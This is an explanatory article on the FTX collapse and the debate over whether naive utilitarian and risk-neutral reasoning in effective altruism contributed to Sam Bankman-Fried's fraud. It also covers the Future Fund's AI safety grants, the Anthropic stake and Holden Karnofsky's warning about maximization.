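# The FTX collapse and the debate over naive utilitarianism in AI safety circles

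## FTX, effective altruism and the money for AI safety

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019, became a billionaire before he was 30 and said he would give nearly all his money away, some of it to work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In November 2022 FTX could not repay its customers and filed for bankruptcy. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for sending billions of dollars of customers' money to a trading firm he also controlled.

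Bankman-Fried was one of the most prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and acts on the answer. He had described his career as an attempt to maximize the good he did, so the collapse set off an argument about moral philosophy as well as crypto. Some critics thought his ethics had led him to the fraud, while leading effective altruists replied that he had abandoned their ethics. Much of the argument depends on a distinction between two ways of being a utilitarian.

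### Naive and sophisticated utilitarianism

Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, judges acts by their results and holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Effective altruism does not require this view. A person can want each donated dollar to do as much good as possible and still think it wrong to lie to raise it. But many effective altruists lean towards utilitarianism, and two of the movement's characteristic ideas fit naturally with utilitarian thinking. One is earning to give, taking a high-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The other is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Far more people may live in the future than live now, so longtermists give great weight to anything that could end human civilisation or permanently damage it, and they rank advanced AI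 high among these threats. These ideas led to a crypto fortune being used to fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes.

Suppose a trader holds $10 million for her clients. She could secretly borrow it for a week and place a bet that she thinks has a 90% chance of doubling the money. If she wins, she returns the $10 million and gives the profit to a charity that saves one life for every $2,000. If she loses, which she thinks has a 10% chance of happening, her clients lose all $10 million. The profit would save 5,000 lives, so the bet's expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is 4,500 lives saved.

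Naive utilitarianism means choosing each act by one's own estimate of its consequences, and breaking rules such as honesty whenever the estimate favours it. A naive utilitarian in the trader's position would borrow the money if they estimated that doing so would have better consequences than not borrowing it.

Sophisticated utilitarianism means judging by consequences while following firm rules in practice, because case-by-case calculation is error-prone and destroys trust. The 90% is the trader's own guess, and she wants the bet to look good. If it fails, she will be strongly tempted to borrow more to win the money back. If the clients find out, they will stop trusting traders, and perhaps the charity too. The estimate of 4,500 lives doesn't account for any of this. A trader who knows she is prone to such mistakes does better, even by utilitarian standards, to rule out secret borrowing altogether.

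Most people would refuse because the money belongs to the clients, without calculating the consequences. They accept common-sense moral constraints, which are widely shared rules, such as those against lying, stealing and breaking promises, that limit what a person may do for a good end. In ordinary cases they and the sophisticated utilitarian behave alike. They could act differently if the stakes were large enough, as with a bet that might save a billion lives, because the utilitarian's rule rests on a judgment about consequences. Whether the rule would hold in such a case is an awkward question for sophisticated utilitarians, and longtermists often discuss stakes of that size.

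### From a lunch in Massachusetts to FTX

Bankman-Fried came to the movement through William MacAskill, a philosopher who had recently co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The two met for lunch in 2012, before a talk MacAskill was giving in the Boston area. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in FTX, later described the meeting as a sales pitch. In the excerpt *Sequoia Capital on how William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried met* (2022), MacAskill presents earning to give as a strategic investment, reasoning that at $2,000 per life, a million dollars could save 500 people and a billion could save half a million.

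Sequoia had a stake in the company and a reason to make the story more appealing. MacAskill describes less of a conversion in his own version, which he gave to Spencer Greenberg (2024) in the podcast episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* Bankman-Fried had already been active on an online forum about utilitarian ethics, where people discussed earning to give. He told MacAskill that his parents, both law professors at Stanford, had brought him up in a consequentialist household. He was weighing earning to give against politics and journalism. On this account, he already had the philosophy when he met MacAskill, who gave him a contact and perhaps some encouragement.

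Six months later Bankman-Fried told MacAskill that he had an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm. He later worked there and gave away a large part of his pay, "plausibly 50%" by MacAskill's guess, mainly to animal welfare but also to groups that promoted effective altruism, including 80,000 Hours. Then he left to start Alameda Research, which he launched in 2017 and which traded cryptocurrency on its own account.

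Alameda nearly collapsed within months. In early 2018 a group of managers and staff told Bankman-Fried that they would leave unless he did, and they left. One former employee recalled that the firm had made between $10 million and $30 million from a gap between crypto prices in Japan and elsewhere, then lost almost all of it through bad trades and mismanagement before the split. This account appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022, in the discussion beneath a letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues. In the same discussion Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at the early Alameda, listed their complaints, including extreme risk-taking and a failure to separate investors' money from the firm's own. Another person who had left Alameda disputed much of Vaughan's account but thought that this part "seems the most true".

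In hindsight, the complaint about mixed-up money looks like the most important warning anyone gave, but it lost force at the time because the firm recovered. According to The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026), Bankman-Fried and his colleagues opened FTX in 2019, and investors valued it at $32 billion in early 2022. MacAskill told Greenberg that some of those who had walked out were by then trading on FTX, and that one of them kept most of his life savings there. He said they had concluded either that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured.

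### The Future Fund and the stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues gave mainly through the FTX Foundation. Its longtermist branch, the FTX Future Fund, opened in late February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund*, promised at least $100 million in grants that year and raised the possibility of $1 billion. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI.

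MacAskill became a part-time, unpaid adviser in January 2022. He helped with strategy, hiring and decisions about how to divide money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Bankman-Fried had wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation, but MacAskill argued against naming the charity after a crypto company. Because of his objection, the Future Fund had its own brand, though people still called it the FTX Future Fund.

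By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them (29%) but only about $20 million of the money (15%). The fund spent more on building up effective altruism ($34 million) and on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million).

The AI grants were small because of how the fund chose them. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to award largely at their own discretion. Staff screened the proposals mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Regrantors picked 60 of the 76 AI grants, at an average of roughly $180,000 each. Another 15 came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks.

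Unchained reported that Bankman-Fried bought 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 through an FTX subsidiary. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic that year as an AI safety and research company. The purchase was about 25 times the size of the Future Fund's AI grants up to mid-2022. Unlike a grant, it gave FTX shares it could sell.

### How the fraud worked

An exchange is supposed to hold its customers' deposits and earn its income from trading fees, so that every customer could withdraw everything on the same day. It should not lend deposits out, as banks are known to do with most of theirs. FTX's terms of service prohibited other uses of the deposits, as MacAskill (2022) noted in *A personal statement on FTX*, and Bankman-Fried had assured customers in a Twitter post, which he later deleted, that FTX never invested their money.

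Alameda was the weak point because it traded with borrowed money. In June 2022 the collapse of Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund, frightened Alameda's lenders, who wanted to be repaid. FTX's leaders used customer deposits to rescue Alameda. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime?*, draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and dates the crucial decisions to the middle and end of that month.

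From then on, FTX owed its customers money it did not have, but this could go unnoticed outside the company. For example, if an exchange takes in $100 and passes $60 to a sister company, it can still pay every withdrawal promptly and in full until customers ask for more than $40, and on an ordinary day they ask for much less.

In November, someone leaked an Alameda balance sheet. Customers lost confidence and rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX was about $8 billion short and could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy that month. MacAskill told Greenberg that more than a million people could not get their money out, and that for some it was most of their savings.

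This is close to the case of the trader who secretly borrows from her clients, except that she borrows in order to give, while the immediate purpose of the June 2022 rescue was to keep Alameda from failing. Someone who wants to call the fraud utilitarian therefore also has to argue that Bankman-Fried wanted to save the firm for the sake of the good its profits would do.

### What happened to the money

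The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Five people signed the letter: Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. The fraud was now a practical as well as a moral problem for people in AI safety who had planned a year's work around such a grant.

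Some recipients had doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty when they took the money. A member of Lightcone, an organisation that runs websites and offices for people concerned with AI risk, wrote under the letter that almost everyone consulted about him had advised assuming that he lied far more than most people, though none of them had expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone still accepted a grant, partly on the reasoning that this would leave more of the other funders' money for better uses, which is also a consequentialist argument, though a mild one.

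The Anthropic shares had become valuable, and they belonged to the bankruptcy estate, which collects a failed company's assets to pay its creditors. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million to buyers including Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer. A little over two months later the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each, for more than $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. The two sales brought in about $1.3 billion, roughly 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The profit does not excuse the fraud, because customers had never agreed to take the risk.

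### Verdict, appeal and pardon request

Authorities in the Bahamas, where FTX was based, arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 and extradited him to the United States. Three of his closest colleagues pleaded guilty: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Bankman-Fried went to trial, and in November 2023 the jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors recommended 40 to 50 years in prison, according to BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million*, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years.

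On 12 June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). The court also left his sentence in place and refused him a new trial (McGreevy, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, 2026).

That same week, news came out that Bankman-Fried had asked President Donald Trump for a pardon. The Justice Department's website listed the request as "pending", according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). Trump had said in January that he did not plan to grant one. Hoffman (2026) pointed out in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn 'Captain Ahab' Judge* that Bankman-Fried had, oddly, chosen a category of clemency that takes effect only after a prisoner has served the sentence. The Ringer reported that he was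 still in prison in late November 2026, just after Netflix had released *The Altruists*, a drama series about him.

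## Bankman-Fried's gambles and Karnofsky's warning about maximization

Two long interviews with Bankman-Fried came out in the spring of 2022, shortly before FTX's leaders used customer deposits to rescue Alameda. In both, he gave moral reasons for taking risks that most people would refuse. That September, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a warning about maximization, effective altruism's central idea, and what can go wrong when people pursue a single end. MacAskill cited the warning in his statement on the collapse.

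### The interviews of spring 2022

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Bankman-Fried in February and released the recording in April (80,000 Hours, 2022). Wiblin asked why he had chosen to do good in such a risky way, by starting a trading firm and then an exchange. Bankman-Fried answered that "more good is more good" and that doing good has no diminishing returns. On this view, saving a second thousand lives matters as much as saving the first thousand.

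He was less sure about money. He thought a donor might eventually run out of useful things to buy, but guessed that this would take at least $100 billion, since fighting a single tropical disease could absorb a billion dollars a year. He concluded that donors should be aggressive and aim for very large successes.

Wiblin then gave the example of staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. For a private person this would be madness, because the second $10 billion would hardly improve their life, but for an altruist, he said, it was "not so crazy". Bankman-Fried completely agreed. They were describing risk neutrality, which means ranking gambles by expected value alone, however likely ruin is.

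Bankman-Fried said he had started FTX on this basis. He gave it a 20% chance of any success, and nobody else at the company was as optimistic. But the big exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, and a fifth of that was several hundred million. Even after discounting that figure, he thought FTX was worth trying. This reasoning isn't dishonest, since people often start companies that will probably fail, and their backers know the odds.

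The economist Tyler Cowen pushed Bankman-Fried much further in an interview recorded in January and released in March with a post on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution's *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried agrees that he is a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. He says he feels very strongly that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

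Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried accepted, on the condition that the second Earth be out of reach of the first, since otherwise people might have settled it anyway and the gain would be smaller. He asked how anyone could know that these were the real odds, but set that doubt aside to answer the hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nothing. He was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, in which hardly anyone would pay much to play a coin game even though its expected prize is infinite. Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

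### Ten rounds of double or nothing

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a risk-neutral player always has a reason to play again. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 Earths. But a single loss destroys everything, so the player has only a 0.51¹⁰ chance, about 0.12% or one in 840, of ending with 1,024 Earths rather than none.

After 100 rounds, the expected value is about seven Earths, but the chance that any are left is a decimal that starts with 29 zeros after the point. Stopping never raises the expected value, so a player who always maximizes it will keep betting. Each bet looks favourable, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

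Now suppose the stake is money and the player can choose how much to risk. Someone who values money logarithmically counts every doubling as equally good, so going from $1 million to $2 million is as good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Going to zero is infinitely bad, so she will never stake everything. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her money at Cowen's odds, she chooses *f* to maximize 0.51 log(1 + *f*) + 0.49 log(1 − *f*). The best choice is *f* = 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of what she has. Gamblers and traders call this rule the Kelly criterion. Her money grows by 0.04% a round on average, compared with 2% for a player who stakes everything, but she would still have 82% of it after ten losses in a row.

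The published summary of Wiblin's interview offered a choice between donating $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of donating $15 billion, and recommended the gamble as "totally rational". After the collapse, Wiblin wrote that he would lean towards the certain billion. He argued that extra money does less good as the total grows, that this happens sooner in a small field such as longtermism, and that some risky projects leave the world worse off than doing nothing. He said he had always believed this, and that by "totally rational" he had meant thinking in expected values, not that donors should maximize expected dollars. Some listeners found this hard to reconcile with what they had heard in the episode.

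The case for the certain billion is less clear than the collapse made it look, because the value of extra money depends on how much a cause already has, including from other people. If other donors have already put up $5 billion, someone with logarithmic values should take the certain billion. If they have put up $20 billion, she should take the gamble, since even winning wouldn't double the total. Small donors can therefore be nearly risk-neutral. But Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried on 80,000 Hours as the biggest single source of funds committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, so his ruin would greatly reduce their funding.

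He seems to have understood that his approach could lead to ruin as well as fortune. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that altruists would be overrepresented among the most successful people "and maybe least successful". But he thought his own ruin unlikely. He told Wiblin that the chance of his giving away less than $1 billion was below 10%, and that something really bad would have to happen first. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine months after that conversation. One missed forecast can't show that his probabilities were generally wrong, but staking nearly everything left him very little room for error.

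### From risk neutrality to fraud

Utilitarianism by itself doesn't settle whether to play Cowen's game, so the game doesn't refute it. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being, so two Earths are better than one and one is better than none. To choose between gambles, a utilitarian also needs a principle about uncertainty. Risk neutrality is one such principle. Another gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a utilitarian who adopted it could refuse the game. A person can also be risk-neutral without being a utilitarian. For example, a trader who cares about nobody else can be risk-neutral about her own money.

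Many utilitarians use expected value because, over a long run of small, independent choices, the gains and losses average out and the policy with the highest expected value almost always comes out ahead. This reasoning doesn't apply to Cowen's game, where a single loss ends the run.

Even together, the two views do not imply that one should commit fraud. Suppose the trader who secretly borrows from her clients plays double or nothing once, at Cowen's odds, with $10 billion of their money. Counting every dollar equally, the expected gain to charity is $5.1 billion and the expected loss to her clients is $4.9 billion, for a net gain of $0.2 billion. If losing also caused more than about $410 million in other damage, the bet would have a negative expected value and a strictly risk-neutral utilitarian would turn it down.

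The bet becomes attractive if a dollar given to charity does far more good than a dollar in a client's account. Many effective altruists believe something like this. The trader would still have to trust her own odds, expect the wider damage to be small, and hold that her clients have no claim on their money apart from the good it does them. Only the last assumption is utilitarian, since the other two are judgments of fact. Nothing Bankman-Fried said in these interviews endorsed taking customers' money.

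### Karnofsky's warning

Karnofsky was an effective altruism insider who had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, before moving to Open Philanthropy. In an earlier series on ethics, he had been sympathetic to a "thin" form of utilitarianism. For years he had thought that critics could fairly attack the movement's behaviour but that its core ideas were solid. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) explained why he had changed his mind. He posted the piece on 2 September 2022, ten weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it mentions neither FTX nor Bankman-Fried.

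Karnofsky's first premise is that maximizing X means putting everything else aside for X. Someone who maximizes the number of lives saved, for example, values honesty and friendship only when they help save lives. Karnofsky thought this was a terrible way to act for anyone who isn't really sure they have the right X.

Karnofsky noted in a parenthesis that his idea "vaguely echoes" a concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The concern is that a system that powerfully maximizes something close to the right goal, but not quite right, is "something of a worst-case event". A weak maximizer with a slightly wrong goal does limited harm because it can't overcome most of the resistance it meets. A powerful one can sacrifice a great deal of what its goal omits for a little more of what it includes. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on this comparison.

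The second premise is that effective altruists disagree about what they are trying to maximize and can't define or reliably measure it. Some longtermists think a future with more people is better, while some who prioritize preventing suffering think nearly the opposite. If both groups maximized without restraint, they would work against each other and have little reason to trust each other.

Karnofsky concluded that embracing the movement's core ideas without limits would be a mistake. He thought members needed to keep adding moderation and pluralism, which means caring about several things that don't reduce to one total. He expected this to take constant effort, because the core ideas lead people toward maximizing.

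Karnofsky's most concrete example was whether utilitarianism tells a fundraiser to be candid when candour would bring in less money. He thought the answer unclear, particularly for longtermists. Suppose that 80% of the utilitarians in the movement decide that their theory supports honesty and 20% decide that it doesn't. He thought the result would be an unusually dishonest community. Someone who dealt with ten randomly chosen members would have about an 89% chance of meeting at least one who was prepared to deceive them. And since honesty works best where it is common, the 20% might give everyone else less reason to be honest. The figures are hypothetical, but they show why a theory can be dangerous even if most of its followers draw the right conclusion from it.

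Karnofsky believed the movement had mostly avoided all this. Its members seemed to him to have unusually high integrity, though he guessed this was more despite utilitarianism than because of it. They wrote like maximizers, but most took a job at an organization with an ambitious mission, gave to carefully chosen charities and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. He was nervous about circles where people showed off how little moderation they accepted, and he thought this good record might not last as the movement grew.

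By then FTX had been using its customers' money for more than two months. Karnofsky's reassurance was about how most members behaved, and he never said there were no bad actors, so one fraud doesn't refute it. But how common bad behaviour was didn't show how much damage it could do, because a single person with enough money could do more than hundreds of minor liars.

Karnofsky's warning is about maximizing the wrong thing. It doesn't cover risk, which was half of what was alarming in the interviews. In Cowen's game, the player knows exactly what is valuable and still almost certainly destroys it.

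### Objections to the warning

A sophisticated utilitarian would reply to Karnofsky that correct maximizing avoids these dangers. People can reach almost any goal more easily when others trust them, so a competent maximizer would be honest. Karnofsky largely agreed, since he thought the pitfalls would be bad for most things one might plausibly maximize. But he doubted that anyone could make this case compelling enough for nearly everyone in the movement to accept it, and his 80/20 example suggests that a majority wouldn't be enough.

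In an appendix, Karnofsky took up a sharper form of the objection, which says that if dishonesty is bad for whatever we should be maximizing, then maximizing isn't to blame, and if dishonesty is good for it, then perhaps dishonesty is just good. He answered that honesty has some value beyond its usefulness, and that he would distrust an argument against it even if the reasoning seemed sound. He added that spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. Effective altruism is a message as well as a theory, and telling thousands of people to maximize the good could reduce it if enough of them did so badly.

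A utilitarian can accept the second answer completely, because it is a claim about the bad consequences of one way of promoting utilitarianism and leaves open whether the theory is true. A co-writer of utilitarianism.net, an online guide to the theory, made a similar point in reply to Karnofsky. He preferred to stress the practical reasons for maximizers to be cooperative, because he thought the principles were correct and that attacking them might strengthen moral views he considered harmful. The remaining disagreement is largely over the empirical question of whether people who learn the principle also absorb the warnings that come with it. Karnofsky was less confident that they do.

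A commenter under Karnofsky's post disputed his account of the pressures on the movement's members. The commenter argued that members want other people to like them, grew up with common-sense morality, and worry about embarrassing the movement, all of which pushes them towards moderation, perhaps too much. Karnofsky had listed confusion about the good as a danger, but the commenter suggested that it might keep people safe, because those who are unsure what is valuable hedge and avoid alienating others who might know better. The commenter compared this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI systems safer by leaving them uncertain about their goals.

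This explains well why most effective altruists behave like other people, but it offers little protection against those who don't. Bankman-Fried didn't sound unsure about what was valuable. He admitted to a lot of uncertainty about facts, but he handled it by estimating. A utilitarian view of the world, he told Cowen, means that "you turn things into numbers, and you decide which number is the biggest". Someone who works like this can be very uncertain and still act boldly on a best guess.

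Another commenter thought Karnofsky's point had a longer history. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered whether consequentialism might imply that people should not believe it. People reason in their own favour, and a utilitarian with sufficiently bad beliefs about the facts can justify nearly anything. Someone who accepts a flat ban on murder would find it harder to justify a killing, because they would have to persuade themselves that it wasn't murder. So the theory might imply that most people should adopt some other morality, and even forget that they had ever been utilitarians, since a belief kept in the background could regain its influence. Parfit added that a few people should go on believing the theory and keep evidence of the self-deception, in case the morality everyone else had adopted became disastrous.

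Parfit's argument supports Karnofsky's practical advice while allowing that utilitarianism may be true. But it has serious problems as a plan for a movement. It would require deceiving people on a large scale to make them honest. Somebody would also have to choose the few who remain utilitarians, and the people keenest to be among them may be the ones who most need to give up utilitarianism. In the spring of 2022, Bankman-Fried would have looked like an obvious choice. The commenter wondered whether effective altruists were meant to be those few, and suggested that they spread virtues instead of utilitarianism.

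### What Karnofsky changed after the collapse

In a forum comment on 21 March 2023, Karnofsky described how the collapse had changed his thinking. He would keep most of his post on maximization, but would make the part about how the movement avoided the pitfalls "less reassuring/reassured". He still expected any community to contain some bad actors, but he now thought a few of them could do much more harm than he had supposed.

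Karnofsky also described his own mistakes. He had some concerns about Bankman-Fried but treated them as somebody else's responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with FTX. Although he had written the warning about maximization, before the collapse he had been coming to think that Open Philanthropy should be less cautious, partly because people connected with FTX seemed to be succeeding that way.

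Karnofsky still called himself an effective altruist, but he doubted that the name "effective altruism" was useful for reaching a wide public. It grouped very different causes together, and it struck him as self-righteous and "punchable". He thought it was probably better to build communities around single problems such as AI risk.

Karnofsky also wanted to write a detailed case against what he called "hard-core utilitarianism". He didn't think he could change effective altruists' values by telling them to be moderate, so someone would have to win the argument on its merits. He said he couldn't promise to write it soon, and he doesn't appear to have published it since. In 2026, Forum writers were still linking to his original post, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, in posts about ideological fanaticism and about leaving the movement after 13 years.

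Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, in which FTX once held a stake. He joined its technical staff in January 2025, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company and was still its president in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). He works mainly on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). He led development of the policy's third version, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* examines.

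## Did utilitarian reasoning lead to the fraud?

On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill posted a thread about the collapse on Twitter. He wasn't yet certain what had happened, but he wrote that if people at FTX had deceived customers and misused their money, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He added that the movement had stressed honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning.

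As proof, he posted passages from his book *What We Owe the Future* and from *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. He linked to Karnofsky's post on maximization and to the guiding principles of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded. Other people had worried that someone might misuse the movement's ideas to cause harm. He had thought this "speculative and unlikely", but now wrote that he had probably been wrong.

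These texts show that prominent effective altruists had warned against harmful means before the collapse, but the texts can't establish whether Bankman-Fried ever accepted the warnings, or whether the movement's other ideas gave him reasons to ignore them.

### The philosophers' replies

Some readers found MacAskill's appeal to constraints odd. If effective altruists act on the best evidence about how to do the most good, they seem to have no reason to stop when the evidence favours breaking a rule. One common answer is that people who break rules for the greater good tend to get caught and damage their cause. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* points out that this answer makes the wrong depend on how others react. Someone who expects to keep a violation secret can talk themselves into it, and FTX's leaders kept theirs secret for months. A sophisticated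 utilitarian has a better reply, which is that people misjudge consequences in their own favour whether or not anyone finds out.

Justin Weinberg agreed in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* that a movement with utilitarian origins can consistently accept constraints, but he doubted that its leaders held them firmly. MacAskill writes in his book that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it brings about the best outcome. Weinberg thought that any philosopher as able as MacAskill could quickly find counterexamples, so he doubted that MacAskill believed the claim in that simple form.

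Weinberg also thought that people outside universities tend to learn a basic version of utilitarianism rather than the careful versions philosophers defend, and that this makes them more willing to accept repugnant conclusions. But he added that crude versions of other moral theories have done harm too, citing crusaders who believed God had sent them to kill. To blame utilitarianism in particular, a critic would need evidence that its crude version does more harm than crude versions of other theories, and one fraud isn't enough evidence.

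*A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (Schliesser 2022), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, made a harsher criticism. Schliesser, a philosopher in Amsterdam, wrote that utilitarians had been involved in coercive eugenics, imperialism and many failed economic policies, yet had never seriously studied the risk that applying their own theory causes harm. When they examine a disaster, he argued, they blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong sort of utilitarianism. He found it telling that MacAskill could call harm from such ideas speculative, as if none had happened before.

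Schliesser criticized how utilitarianism's defenders respond to failure, and said he wasn't implicating the theory in the apparent fraud itself. MacAskill's thread is a fair example of the response he criticized. The distinction between naive and sophisticated utilitarianism can become another such response if people use it to blame every bad result on the naive kind. Kian Mintz-Woo replied on Daily Nous that utilitarians do examine the risk of such results when they debate whether anyone should decide by calculating consequences directly. That is true of the theory, but Schliesser wanted a study of what its followers have done.

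In the same discussion, Avram Hiller thought the theory itself was partly at fault. In his view, classical utilitarians are committed to being risk neutral and to giving no extra weight to people they have a special relationship with, such as their own customers. He challenged them to give up some of these commitments or say that FTX was a gamble worth taking that happened to fail. But he also thought that staking customers' money was short-sighted, and that FTX could have grown more safely without doing so.

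### What MacAskill knew about Bankman-Fried

Schliesser also noticed that MacAskill's thread left out the lunch at which he had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give. Others asked about MacAskill's dealings with Elon Musk. In 2022, when Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him an offer to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!"

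By then MacAskill had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, at least three people had cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Beckstead and Karnofsky received warnings too. The most persistent critic was Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism before co-founding Alameda with Bankman-Fried.

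In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers confronted Bankman-Fried at Alameda's office in Berkeley. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out, and he left the room without answering. The next day he refused, and the four resigned along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

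TIME also reported that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor", according to an email between senior figures in the movement. A former Alameda engineer, Naia Bouscal, said MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. MacAskill told Greenberg that he remembered a heated conversation about a different matter, and that Mac Aulay didn't think he had meant to intimidate her. None of the early staff told TIME that they had foreseen fraud on this scale or warned of a specific crime.

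MacAskill gave his account in April 2024, in interviews with Greenberg and the podcaster Sam Harris and in comments on the Forum. He said that his lawyers had advised him not to speak, and that when he had a post ready in March 2023, the law firm investigating the movement's links with FTX strongly objected. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) writes that people who had left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at managing and always wanting to double down. They expected Alameda to fail, and he believed them. When it prospered instead, he changed his mind about Bankman-Fried, as some of them had.

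This explains why MacAskill stopped worrying about Alameda's survival, but success in business is weak evidence of honesty. A commenter noted that MacAskill listed only business failings, while TIME's sources said they had also warned him about Bankman-Fried's lying. The split does seem to have had several causes. Ben West, one of the managers who left, recalled mainly that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings, and that Alameda earned less than it would have by holding bitcoin.

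MacAskill's best evidence is that former critics later advised the Future Fund, took its grants or traded on FTX. Another commenter, huw, thought this meaningless because staying close to FTX meant staying close to money. That doubt is reasonable for the grants, but less so for people who kept much of their own savings on the exchange, because they seem to have believed it was safe.

MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would leave him more to give away. MacAskill said he had no firm view on this and only wanted Bankman-Fried and Musk to talk. Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which could have come to more than $100 billion, and MacAskill wanted to influence how Musk spent it. But MacAskill also personally vouched for Bankman-Fried, which goes well beyond introducing them.

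### What Bankman-Fried said about stealing

The earliest evidence of Bankman-Fried's motives comes from posts he wrote in May 2012, when he was 20. Ryan Carey, a longtime effective altruist, quoted them in the comments on Greenberg's Forum post *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (2024). Bankman-Fried discussed a case in which a driver, Paul, gives someone a lift in return for a promise of money. If the passenger would give the money to an animal charity and Paul would spend it on cigarettes, he thought a utilitarian passenger should keep the money, provided this had no bad consequences later. Paul might foresee this and refuse the lift. In that case, Bankman-Fried wrote, the passenger's mistake was "letting Paul know that you're an act utilitarian, not in being one". An act utilitarian judges each act by its own consequences.

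He then applied this reasoning to theft. He wrote that he could spend other people's money better than they could, but that stealing it wouldn't be the utilitarian thing to do because he might go to jail. He agreed that following rules is usually wise and that in practice stealing is "basically never" justified.

That conclusion sounds like sophisticated utilitarianism, but Bankman-Fried talked mainly about penalties, not about lost trust or his own errors of judgment, and penalties matter less to someone who expects to escape them. Still, he wrote these posts about hypothetical cases as a 20-year-old student, ten years before FTX's leaders used customer deposits to rescue Alameda. They show how he reasoned long before he had a public reputation to protect.

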